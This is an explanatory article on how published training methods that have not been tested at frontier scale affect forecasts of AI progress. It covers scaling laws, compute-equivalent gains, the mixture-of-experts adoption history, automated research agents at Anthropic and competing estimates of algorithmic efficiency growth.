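# How research methods not yet tested at frontier scale affect forecasts of AI progress

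## How a published method reaches a frontier model and how forecasts count it

A *method* is any change in how developers build or train a model, such as a new kind of network layer, a better rule for adjusting the model's internal numbers, or a different way of picking the training text. Researchers publish far more methods than anyone has tried in the largest models. They typically compare two small models, one with the change and one without, and report how much the change helped. A forecaster predicting AI capabilities three years ahead has to decide how much to rely on that result. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the change still helps in a model trained with a million times more computation.

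*Frontier scale* is the amount of computation that goes into the largest models of a given date. An *untested method* is a published one with no public evidence that it works at that scale, though a laboratory may well have tried it and kept the result private. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how far AI was speeding up research at the company Anthropic, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". A list of which methods work in large models would presumably fit that description.

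### Training, loss and scaling laws

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*.

Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The best-known form of *post-training*, the second stage, is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants during post-training.

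*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. If the model gave probability p_i to the token that in fact came i-th in a test text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N).

Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Raising e to the power L gives the *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave losses on the company's internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is customary, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to about 2.1. Small differences in loss can accompany very large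 differences in what a model can do.

Loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises, and a *scaling law* is a curve that researchers fit to this relation. A common form is

L(C) = E + k × C^(−α),

where C is training compute, k and α are constants that the researchers estimate from experiments, and E is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself. (Pachocki notes that nobody knows how high the floor is.) The practical use of such a curve is to save money. Developers train a series of small, cheap models, fit the curve, and read off what a much larger model should achieve, a practice that MIT News describes as standard for anyone with a limited budget.

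Because the exponent α is small, large differences in compute produce only small differences in loss. If α is 0.05, for example, doubling the compute removes only about 3.4 percent of the loss above the floor, and a 1 percent error in measuring that part of the loss looks like a difference of some 22 percent in compute. A researcher who claims that a method saves a fifth of the training compute is therefore claiming a difference of only about 1 percent in the loss above the floor.

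### From first paper to release

Researchers nearly always test a new method first at small scale. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for each original paper. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, counting every model its inventors trained for the paper. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is 2.5 million times larger. About half of the 36 innovations needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model.

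So a small first test is not evidence against a method. But Barnett started from methods that developers had already adopted, so we can't tell from that list how many methods with equally promising small-scale results were never adopted. Some of those results were not real improvements. The researchers may have tuned the new method carefully and the old one hardly at all, or trained too few models to distinguish the gain from chance variation. The second mistake is easy to make when a one-percent difference in loss counts as a large improvement.

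Independent replication ought to catch such errors. Another group puts the method into its own code, with its own data and settings, and looks for the same gain. Often nobody tries this, or the replication is as small as the original. Barnett notes that only some papers in the catalogue include large-scale validation, and that the evidence that a method keeps working with scale is often spread over several follow-up papers. Even a correctly measured gain over an old baseline may vanish against a current one, because another method already in use does the same job. Two methods that each save 30 percent may therefore save no more together than either does alone.

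A laboratory then tests the methods that look good enough in a series of progressively larger training runs. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that someone has an idea, proves it out "at different points in scale", and tries to understand what went wrong. A team might train pairs of models, with and without the change, at 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, fit a curve to each series, and estimate whether the gap between the curves will persist at 10^26. But Douglas said that "you never actually know if the trend will hold". It has held very well for some changes, while others helped small models and hurt large ones. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, quotes a similar remark from Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, about innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at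 large scale". Both remarks are recollections rather than counts, but they come from people who had seen the failures, which most outsiders have not.

The series of runs can also lead a laboratory to reject a method that would work at a larger scale. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model, would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2, and so would training a model to reason at length. Both became important in much larger models. Many ideas never get a large test, so a method can be dropped without anyone having shown that it fails. Douglas said that coming up with ideas was not the hard part, because researchers have long lists of them and must choose which to pursue on poor information.

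A frontier training run is harder to manage than a small experiment. *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, draws on a discussion in which OpenAI staff described training that model. They made several very large "de-risking runs" beforehand. The run needed more computers than one cluster could supply, so the engineers had to change how the system kept track of its state. They also chased a fault that crashed the run perhaps once in a hundred or once in a thousand steps, which one of them called very easy to dismiss. They estimated that things that looked really bad turned out to be fine about half the time. In these conditions, a method that saves ten percent of the compute but makes training slightly less stable is not worth the risk, and a team may leave it out for reasons that no small experiment would reveal. Even a successful run doesn't show how much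 each method contributed, because developers put many changes into a frontier model at once and can hardly afford to train a second one with a single change removed.

The public may never see a frontier model that uses a new method. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed an account by the research firm SemiAnalysis of Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model that Anthropic had announced but never released. According to SemiAnalysis, the training went well, and Anthropic used the model to generate training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's prices make this plausible, since it charged $75 per million output tokens for the earlier Claude 3.0 Opus and $15 for Sonnet. More recently, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported METR's finding that three unreleased Anthropic models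 had finished training between July and October 2026. A method could be in daily use in models like these while outside observers still count it as untested.

### The number that enters a forecast

To compare methods with each other and with the effect of buying more computers, researchers measure each method's gain in terms of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a paper led by Hans Gundlach, defines this *compute-equivalent gain* for a switch from an old way of training, A, to a new one, A′. It is the factor f(C) for which training with A′ on C/f(C) FLOP gives the same performance as training with A on C FLOP. The factor is a function of C because it may differ with the amount of compute.

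Suppose a method is worth 2×, meaning that a run of 10^25 FLOP with the method matches a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP without it. Researchers say the run with the method has an *effective compute* of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. On a graph of capability against compute, Epoch AI pictures the method as shifting the whole curve to the left, so each level of capability takes half as much compute.

Gains multiply, at least when the methods do not overlap. If G is the product of all the gains since some starting date, effective compute is G × C, and the scaling law becomes

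L = E + k × (G × C)^(−α).

Here G has exactly the same effect as C. A forecaster who projects only the number of chips leaves out G, which is half of the expression.

A forecaster typically projects how fast training compute will grow, multiplies by an assumed yearly growth in G, relates effective compute to some measure of capability, and finds the date when the total crosses a threshold. People inside the laboratories reason similarly. According to The Decoder, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that the company can project what an order of magnitude more computing power, together with efficiency gains, should bring, and that GPT-4.5 performed as expected for a model with that name. The assumption about G can change a forecast substantially. Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model, one of the best-known forecasts of human-level AI, originally gave a median date of around 2050. Epoch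 AI relays the criticism that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra assumed too little progress in software.

An example with invented numbers shows how an untested method could change such a forecast. Training compute grows fourfold a year and G threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold, and the threshold is a thousand times today's level. The forecast date is then about 2.8 years away. If a single method now turns out to work at frontier scale and doubles effective compute, on top of everything already assumed, the date becomes a little over three months earlier, and the shift is the same for a threshold a million times today's level. If a stream of such methods raises the yearly growth of G from threefold to fourfold, the date becomes about three and a half months earlier for the lower threshold and about seven months earlier for the higher one. A forecaster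 therefore has to ask whether untested methods add a one-time gain or a faster rate of growth, and the difference between the two increases with the length of the forecast.

Adding a paper's gain "on top of everything already assumed" risks counting it twice, because forecasters usually estimate the growth of G from the record of finished models, not by adding up papers. In a 2024 analysis of 231 language models, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of a little under threefold a year (other estimates differ widely). That figure covers whatever made the models better, including improved data, and Epoch AI says its statistical model cannot reliably estimate the effect of specific innovations. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from the overall rate and a paper's reported gain how much of that gain the rate already includes.

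### Three kinds of untested method

*Small efficiency changes* fit the arithmetic best. They leave the model much as it was and make training somewhat more efficient. Examples include a simpler way of keeping the numbers inside the network in range and a better filter for the training text. One of the OpenAI staff who discussed GPT-4.5 expected a period of stacking such gains in the use of data, "10% here, 20% there". Seven gains of 10% multiply to about 1.95, nearly a doubling, if they do not overlap. Some of these changes carry almost no risk of making the model worse. Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations used negligible compute in their original tests, and many of these nine perform mathematically the same operations faster, so the trained model comes out the same. Developers still have to test whether the speed-up holds on a very large number of chips, which takes a lot of hardware but only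 for a short time.

*New architectures and optimizers* replace the design of the network or the rule by which training adjusts it. The standard example is the Transformer, which displaced an older architecture called the LSTM. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that its introduction was worth almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. A laboratory that adopts a new architecture must usually retune its other settings and rewrite software that it has spent years making fast. It also has more reason to distrust the small tests, because a change this central can alter the slope of the scaling curve as well as its position. If the slope changes, a single multiplier measured on a small model can overstate or understate the gain at frontier scale.

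*New ways of training or reasoning that add abilities* hardly show up in pretraining loss. The clearest evidence is in figures that Kaplan published in December 2026, as reported by IT之家. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss: about 0.904 for the first two and 0.902 for o3. Yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarizes performance on benchmarks. The gain came from reinforcement learning that taught the later models to reason before answering. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, at 0.876, but scores only 137. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reached the same conclusion from OpenAI's own curve, on which loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

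Forecasters can still express the gain from a method of this kind as a compute equivalent if they use a benchmark in place of loss. They then estimate how much more compute the older approach would have needed for the same score. For early reasoning models, Epoch AI cites a factor of roughly ten on tests of science and mathematics. But the factor changes with the test, and it is not really meaningful where no affordable amount of ordinary pretraining would have reached the score. Forecasts based on effective compute alone are weakest here, as is the early small-scale evidence, because a small model may lack the skills that the training is supposed to draw out.

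There are three views on how much a forecast should add for published methods that have not yet been tried at frontier scale. Some hold that good ideas have accumulated faster than laboratories could try them, so progress should run ahead of its past trend as more of them reach large models. Others reply that there were always untried papers and a few of them worked every year, so the measured growth of G already includes their effect and adding them again would count them twice. A third view is that ideas were never scarce. If laboratories already have more candidates than they can test in large runs, the pace depends on the compute available for testing, and another thousand papers will change the forecast very little.

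## The view that papers not yet scaled up are a reserve of future progress

Many published ideas were tested only on the hardware available to their authors, and nobody has since tried them in a model of modern size. People who expect rapid progress from these ideas call them an "innovation overhang". They think the literature of computer science and neuroscience contains many ideas that were never followed up. Scaling up forgotten ideas on modern hardware, or combining the assumptions of two existing papers, should therefore produce many successes even if most attempts fail. If they are right, AI could advance quickly without anyone having a fundamentally new idea.

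Papers not yet scaled up, however many there are, are a reserve of future progress only if researchers dropped many of the ideas for reasons unrelated to merit, such as a lack of compute or attention. Each test must also take little enough compute and labor that a low success rate doesn't matter. Somebody has to run the tests, and automated researchers could do this. These are AI agents that read a paper, write the code, run the experiment and report the result. Trying a minor change in a very large model mostly takes compute, while trying a hundred unfamiliar ideas in small models mostly takes researchers' time, with many weeks of reading, coding and debugging. Agents that do this work at low cost would therefore remove most of the expense of testing those ideas.

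*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* makes a similar case about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda can direct a future AI system doing research to a problem it might not have chosen. An abandoned paper on network design could do the same.

Much better training methods probably exist. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, estimated that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations by the age of 30. AI developers had already used more training compute than that, so Erdil concluded that where AI still fell short of people, it mainly lacked a better algorithm. To estimate how soon developers might find one, Erdil assumed that the total compute needed for the search was equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between what they had already used (at most about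 10^30 FLOP) and 10^45 FLOP, an upper limit based on evolution. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of those fifteen orders of magnitude, giving a 20 percent chance of finding the algorithm by then, which Erdil halved to 10 percent to allow for errors in the model. This calculation covers every possible algorithm, so it gives no reason to think that the missing one has already been published.

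### How low the success rate can be

A small test takes little compute. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 experiments in which someone changed a training or inference recipe and measured the effect. In one set-up, using a language model with 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), 480 experiments took 8,572 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about 18 each. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, each test used about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a four-millionth of a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

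If an old method cut the compute for a 10^26 FLOP run by 5 percent, it would save 5 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for about 190,000 small tests of roughly 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP each. A laboratory could therefore test published methods almost indiscriminately and still save compute overall if one in 100,000 worked this well.

The laboratory can test fewer ideas if it has to confirm the results in larger models. If each promising idea needs further runs totalling 10^23 FLOP, the same compute saving is enough for only 50 ideas. The overhang argument can therefore hold if the success rate is tiny among all papers, but not if it is tiny among those that have already passed a small test. Studies of replication in larger models are meant to measure this second rate. The first test also takes more compute for methods that add abilities. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter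 model to write code, each experiment took about 400 chip-hours.

### Automated researchers as testers of old ideas

Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" work when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, AI at least did large parts under close direction, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges a risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The estimate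 covers every kind of research and engineering, so it doesn't show whether anyone uses Claude to work through old papers.

Other results are more directly relevant to that job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports progress on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. Many neglected papers would be harder to reproduce because they come without usable code. Anthropic also asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

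Agents can also run the whole research cycle. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that turns a language model's ideas into code, runs them and uses the scores to guide the search. The system cut the time needed to train nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, and raised the score on a post-training task from 48.0 to 69.4 percent. The findings may also accumulate. In *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark with nine goals for making language models more efficient, ideas that agents found for one goal were useful starting points for another, and a program that combined selected ideas could improve the model's quality. This is similar to how believers in the overhang imagine existing papers being recombined.

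Automated research still takes some labour. *Athanor* (2026), which presents a system for automated post-training research, argues that as agents improve, the difficulty moves from thinking of plausible ideas to executing and verifying them. Without software that manages the experiments, an agent spends hours debugging the training infrastructure and rebuilds the same machinery every time.

The argument is weakest on whether methods that work in small models also work in large ones, as Anthropic's most striking result shows. The company gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured success by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week.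 The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using some $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Even with a thousand such successes in small models, a laboratory would not know which of the methods to use in its large ones.

After investigating Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express reports that much of the speed-up came from people using AI as a research assistant. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's view as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Research compute also grew, and after accounting for that growth, Tadepalli (2026),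 in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes more than half of the speed-up to causes other than AI.

### Choosing which papers to test

If a model can predict which papers will work, a laboratory can test those first. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two competing ideas from conference papers had scored better on benchmarks. Ordinary models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, did about as well as guessing. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, GPT-4.1 with a literature search tool chose correctly on 77 percent of 1,585 newer pairs. On 45 pairs about language processing, it was right 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 48.9 percent for the majority vote of five human experts. The size of that lead is uncertain because it amounts to only seven pairs, but the experts clearly found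 the task very hard.

This matters for the first premise, that researchers dropped good ideas for bad reasons. If specialists can hardly tell from a description which of two methods will perform better, researchers probably weren't very accurate in choosing which ideas to pursue either, and some of the ideas they neglected should be good.

The newer study by Wang and colleagues found that records of earlier experiments help a great deal in predicting which changes work best. They asked Claude Opus 5 to rank changes whose results it had not seen, and compared its ranking with the measured one by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation over five set-ups was 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same set-up. Records from other set-ups also helped, raising the average in a separate group of pretraining tests from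 0.63 to 0.73. When the model could pick three of sixteen changes to test, records from other set-ups halved the difference in gain between the best of its picks and the best of all sixteen.

However, the models in those pretraining tests had only 100 to 190 million parameters, and Wen and colleagues took their correct answers from published results, mostly at academic scale. Both studies therefore show that AI can predict the outcomes of small experiments, which already take little compute to run. Neither tested whether AI can predict which gains in small models will persist in large ones, which would be much more useful to a forecaster.

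### An idea that waited: mixture of experts

Sparse mixture-of-experts layers are a well-known case of a published idea that took years to become standard. In an ordinary "dense" Transformer, every token passes through essentially the whole network. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large block of the network with n separate blocks, called experts, and adds a small router that scores the experts for each token. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs:

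y = g_1(x) × E_1(x) + … + g_n(x) × E_n(x).

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i(x) is the weight from the router, which is zero for all but k experts. Raising the number of experts, n, gives the model more parameters to store what it learns, while the computation for each token depends mainly on k. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token.

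Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published an early version of the mixture-of-experts method in 1991. In January 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google applied the sparse form to language models, the largest of which had 137 billion parameters. The French company Mistral released Mixtral, the first widely used open model of this kind, in December 2023. DeepSeek-V3 followed a year later, and during 2025 Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI all released large open models with mixture-of-experts layers. Developers of large open models thus adopted the method about seven or eight years after the Google work.

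Adoption was slow partly because Shazeer and colleagues had placed their experts between LSTM layers, a few months before the Transformer appeared and went on to replace the LSTM. Most of the other causes were practical. If a batch of b tokens spreads evenly over n experts and each token goes to k of them, each expert receives only k × b / n tokens. With 4,096 tokens, 256 experts and 8 experts per token, that is 128 tokens each, and chips are inefficient on such small batches. A much larger batch spread over many chips solves this, but sending tokens between chips to reach their experts requires a very fast network. The router can also keep choosing the same few experts, which then get more training and score higher still, so developers have to add a penalty for uneven use. Every expert has to sit in memory even when idle, so a researcher with a single chip was usually better off with a dense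 model. When William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Shazeer presented a simplified version in 2021, they attributed the slow adoption to complexity, communication overhead and unstable training.

The history of mixture of experts partly supports the overhang view. A useful method was in print for years while most developers of large models did without it, until better hardware and software made it worthwhile. (How much it saves may depend on the scale of training.) But the idea had not been forgotten. Google used it in a translation model with 600 billion parameters in 2020 and in a language model with 1.6 trillion in 2021. The delay came largely from the engineering needed on large clusters, and an agent running 18-hour tests on a small model would not have shortened it much. Mixture of experts is also a poor guide to the average neglected paper, because it was unusually successful. Anthropic names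 it alongside the Transformer as an example of the rare breakthroughs that arrive years apart.

### Whether laboratories have already tried and rejected them

Laboratories read the same papers as academic researchers, but they have more compute and a strong commercial reason to use anything that works. If a promising method from 2021 is still absent from every known frontier model, perhaps several laboratories tried it, found that it failed and did not publish the result. The reserve could then consist mostly of methods that laboratories have already tried and rejected.

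Anthropic's redactions of METR's report show that the secrecy is real. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data METR saw included the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning. A company that keeps its successful methods secret has little reason to publish the ones that failed, because that would help its rivals avoid the same failures.

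Defenders of the overhang can reply that the private attempts may have been few or badly tuned. Douglas's remark that researchers have long lists of ideas and must choose among them suggests that the methods in many papers were never tried. A laboratory may also reject a good method because it doesn't suit the current recipe. One experiment collected by Wang and colleagues tested a variant of Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters. Most similar changes had helped in other set-ups, and a simple forecast from those cases predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. The actual result was worse by 0.036. This recipe already used Muon, so the researchers were changing something that the other set-ups had lacked. A team that saw only this result might have given up on a change that was useful elsewhere, while an outsider who saw only the earlier gains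 would have wrongly expected it to help here too.

Meta's Llama 3 is a public example of a laboratory passing over a method that worked. In 2024, Meta's engineers said they had chosen a dense design over mixture of experts to keep training as stable as possible. DeepSeek-V3 came out that December with mixture-of-experts layers, and Meta used them in Llama 4 in April 2025. Choosing a dense design for Llama 3 was reasonable, but anyone who concluded from it that mixture of experts fails in large models would have been wrong.

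How far a lack of visible use should count against a paper depends on how many methods laboratories have tried and how well they tried them. Let w be the share of published methods that would work at frontier scale, a the chance that a laboratory has tested a given method there, r the chance that such a test wrongly rejects one that works, and d the chance that outsiders hear of a successful adoption. Assume that laboratories never adopt a method that fails. Among the methods that outsiders count as untested, the share that would work and that no laboratory yet uses is then

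w × (1 − a(1 − r)) / (1 − w × a(1 − r) × d).

With invented values of 10 percent for w and 50 percent for d, the result is about 1 percent if laboratories have tested 90 percent of methods and made no mistakes. It rises to 5.6 percent if they wrongly rejected half of the good ones. With the same error rate but only 30 percent of methods tested, it is 8.6 percent, close to the 10 percent a forecaster would have assumed without considering private tests. Nobody outside the laboratories knows a or r, so the objection could remove nearly the whole reserve or almost none of it.

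Automated researchers probably strengthen the objection over time. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. If agents can test methods from old papers cheaply, the laboratories can do so before outsiders, with more compute and with private records of earlier experiments to help them choose which methods to try. Each month that they could have tried an old method but show no sign of using it makes it slightly less likely that the method works.

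## The view that past trends already include untested methods

Even if many neglected papers would work in large models, a forecast may not need a correction for them. The Transformer was an untested method in the summer of 2017, when its inventors had tried it mainly on translation, and many other papers from that year led to no further progress. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of language models covered 2012 to 2023, so the rate of progress it found includes the gains from the Transformer and from every other paper whose methods those models used. A forecaster who extends that rate already assumes that today's untested papers will contribute about as much as past ones did, so adding a bonus for them would count the same gains twice.

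The size of the stock doesn't matter by itself. Suppose developers adopt n new methods in frontier models in a year, and let m be the average of the natural logarithms of their compute-equivalent gains. If the gains don't overlap, the accumulated gain G grows in that year by a factor of

e^(n × m).

This expression does not include the number of untested papers. A larger stock of them can speed up progress only by raising n or m, and it could do that in the past too. There are more papers than ever, as there were in almost every earlier year. A forecaster who starts from the measured rate should adjust it only if there is some reason to think that n × m will differ from its past value.

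Believers in an overhang can reply that the measured rate includes only the methods that developers adopted, and that the good methods they passed over in 2017 remain available. That is true, but those methods affect a forecast only if developers start adopting them faster than before. The real disagreement is over whether the rate at which methods enter frontier models is changing.

### What could change the flow

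More compute lets a laboratory run more large tests, and some methods become worthwhile only in large models. The past rate of adopting new methods comes from years when training compute grew quickly. If that growth slows, new methods may reach frontier models more slowly too, and forecasts based on the past trend would then need a downward adjustment for untested methods. The connection may be weak, though, since Epoch AI has noted a recent year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

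Similarly, the number of researchers grew throughout the period that the estimates cover, so only faster growth than before would justify a higher rate. It is also unclear how much progress extra research effort produces. Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold above which AI systems doing their own research would make progress accelerate without further help.

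If laboratories keep their best methods secret, progress can continue at the old rate while they publish less and less of the research behind it. A forecaster would then learn little about the trend by counting promising papers. Secrecy can also slow the spread of methods between laboratories. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them.

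Automation is the best reason to expect a change in the flow of new methods. According to thezvi, METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled relative to a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, while Tadepalli, as the previous section reported, attributes more than half to other causes. OpenAI's account is closer to Tadepalli's. Its pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 than before, which it attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. But Pachocki also points to a long history of simple insights that researchers missed for years, and thinks it is conceivable that many fundamental advances in pretraining will come in quick succession as soon as 2027. The overhang view predicts this kind of change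 in the flow.

A forecaster who accepts this evidence should raise the yearly rate only once. Some increase is reasonable if the forecast starts from a rate from before 2024. The doubled rate of 2026 already includes whatever the agents are finding in old papers, so adding a separate bonus for those papers would repeat the original mistake of counting them twice.

Progress in AI capabilities has probably accelerated once already. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, on which GPT-5 is about 0.55 units above GPT-4.5. They found that the trend through the best models at each date steepened in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This test alone is fairly weak evidence, because it also detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average in artificial data that had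 none. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, after fitting several kinds of curve to past data and checking which best predicted data held back from the fit. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

So one family of methods may have nearly doubled the rate of improvement, which is evidence against treating the trend as a law. But it doesn't show that forecasters should raise their forecasts for every promising paper, because a forecaster in 2023 would have had to know which of the thousands of untested ideas would turn out to be the important one. Ignoring them all also caused only a modest error over a short period. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend as of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, it only slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

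### How fast older capabilities come to need less compute

The double-counting argument is only as useful as the rate it tells forecasters to rely on, and estimates of that rate differ enormously. There are two ways to make one. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls the simpler one "lines on a graph". A researcher picks a level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draws a line through them. If the level took C_1 FLOP at one date and C_2 FLOP t years later, the required compute fell each year by a factor of

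(C_1 / C_2)^(1/t).

An analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025 did this for several levels on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the better-supported levels was nearly 60-fold. Rates for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. Each line includes only a handful of models, so one unusual model can change the slope completely.

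A critic objected that two of the models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which made it easy for later models to match them with less. When the analyst removed both, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Other objections are harder to test. Developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and benchmark questions leak into the training text, so a later model may score as well as an earlier one without being as capable. For the next year, the analyst expected 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. The critic's prediction for one particular level implied a similar figure, about 13-fold.

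These figures measure *catch-up progress*, which is how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Forecasting what the best models will do requires a measure of *frontier progress*, which is how far improved methods raise the capability of the best model that a given amount of compute can produce. Catch-up is usually easier because followers know that the goal is reachable and may know something about how the leader reached it. They can also use *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3 percent of its training compute. This was possible only because someone had already trained BERT, and the developer of the world's most capable model has no better model to learn from.

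Frontier progress is much harder to measure. To measure it strictly, a researcher would have to know how good a 2020 model, for example, would have been if its developers had trained it with 2026 compute, and nobody trained such a model.

### Separating better methods from more compute

The other approach is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho and colleagues assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b,

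where F is training compute, k is the amount by which capability rises when ln(F) rises by one, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Compute and methods improved at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects with a fit to all models. The researchers therefore estimated k from families of models that shared a recipe and differed mainly in compute. They had enough data for three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models not produced by distillation, b rose by 0.297 a year. The required compute therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

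That central figure depends heavily on which model family is used. The slope from Llama 2 alone gives fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1's gives twentyfold. The researchers couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 gained so little from additional compute, and they trusted its result less. Across all three families, the plausible range is from no progress to fiftyfold. When they looked at the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not those were the most capable, the central estimate rose to about ninefold, with a range of threefold to fortyfold.

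Parker Whitfill has raised another problem, which Ho discusses and calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". An earlier model of Ho's assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. If the laboratories with the most compute are also the most skilful, a fit that ignores skill overestimates the effect of compute and underestimates how fast methods improve. If weaker laboratories use extra compute to make up for poor methods, the fit overestimates how fast methods improve. Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than Ho's estimate of threefold a year, which on a logarithmic scale would mean only about 13 percent a year.

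| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in required compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 analysis | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | about 3× | 8 months |
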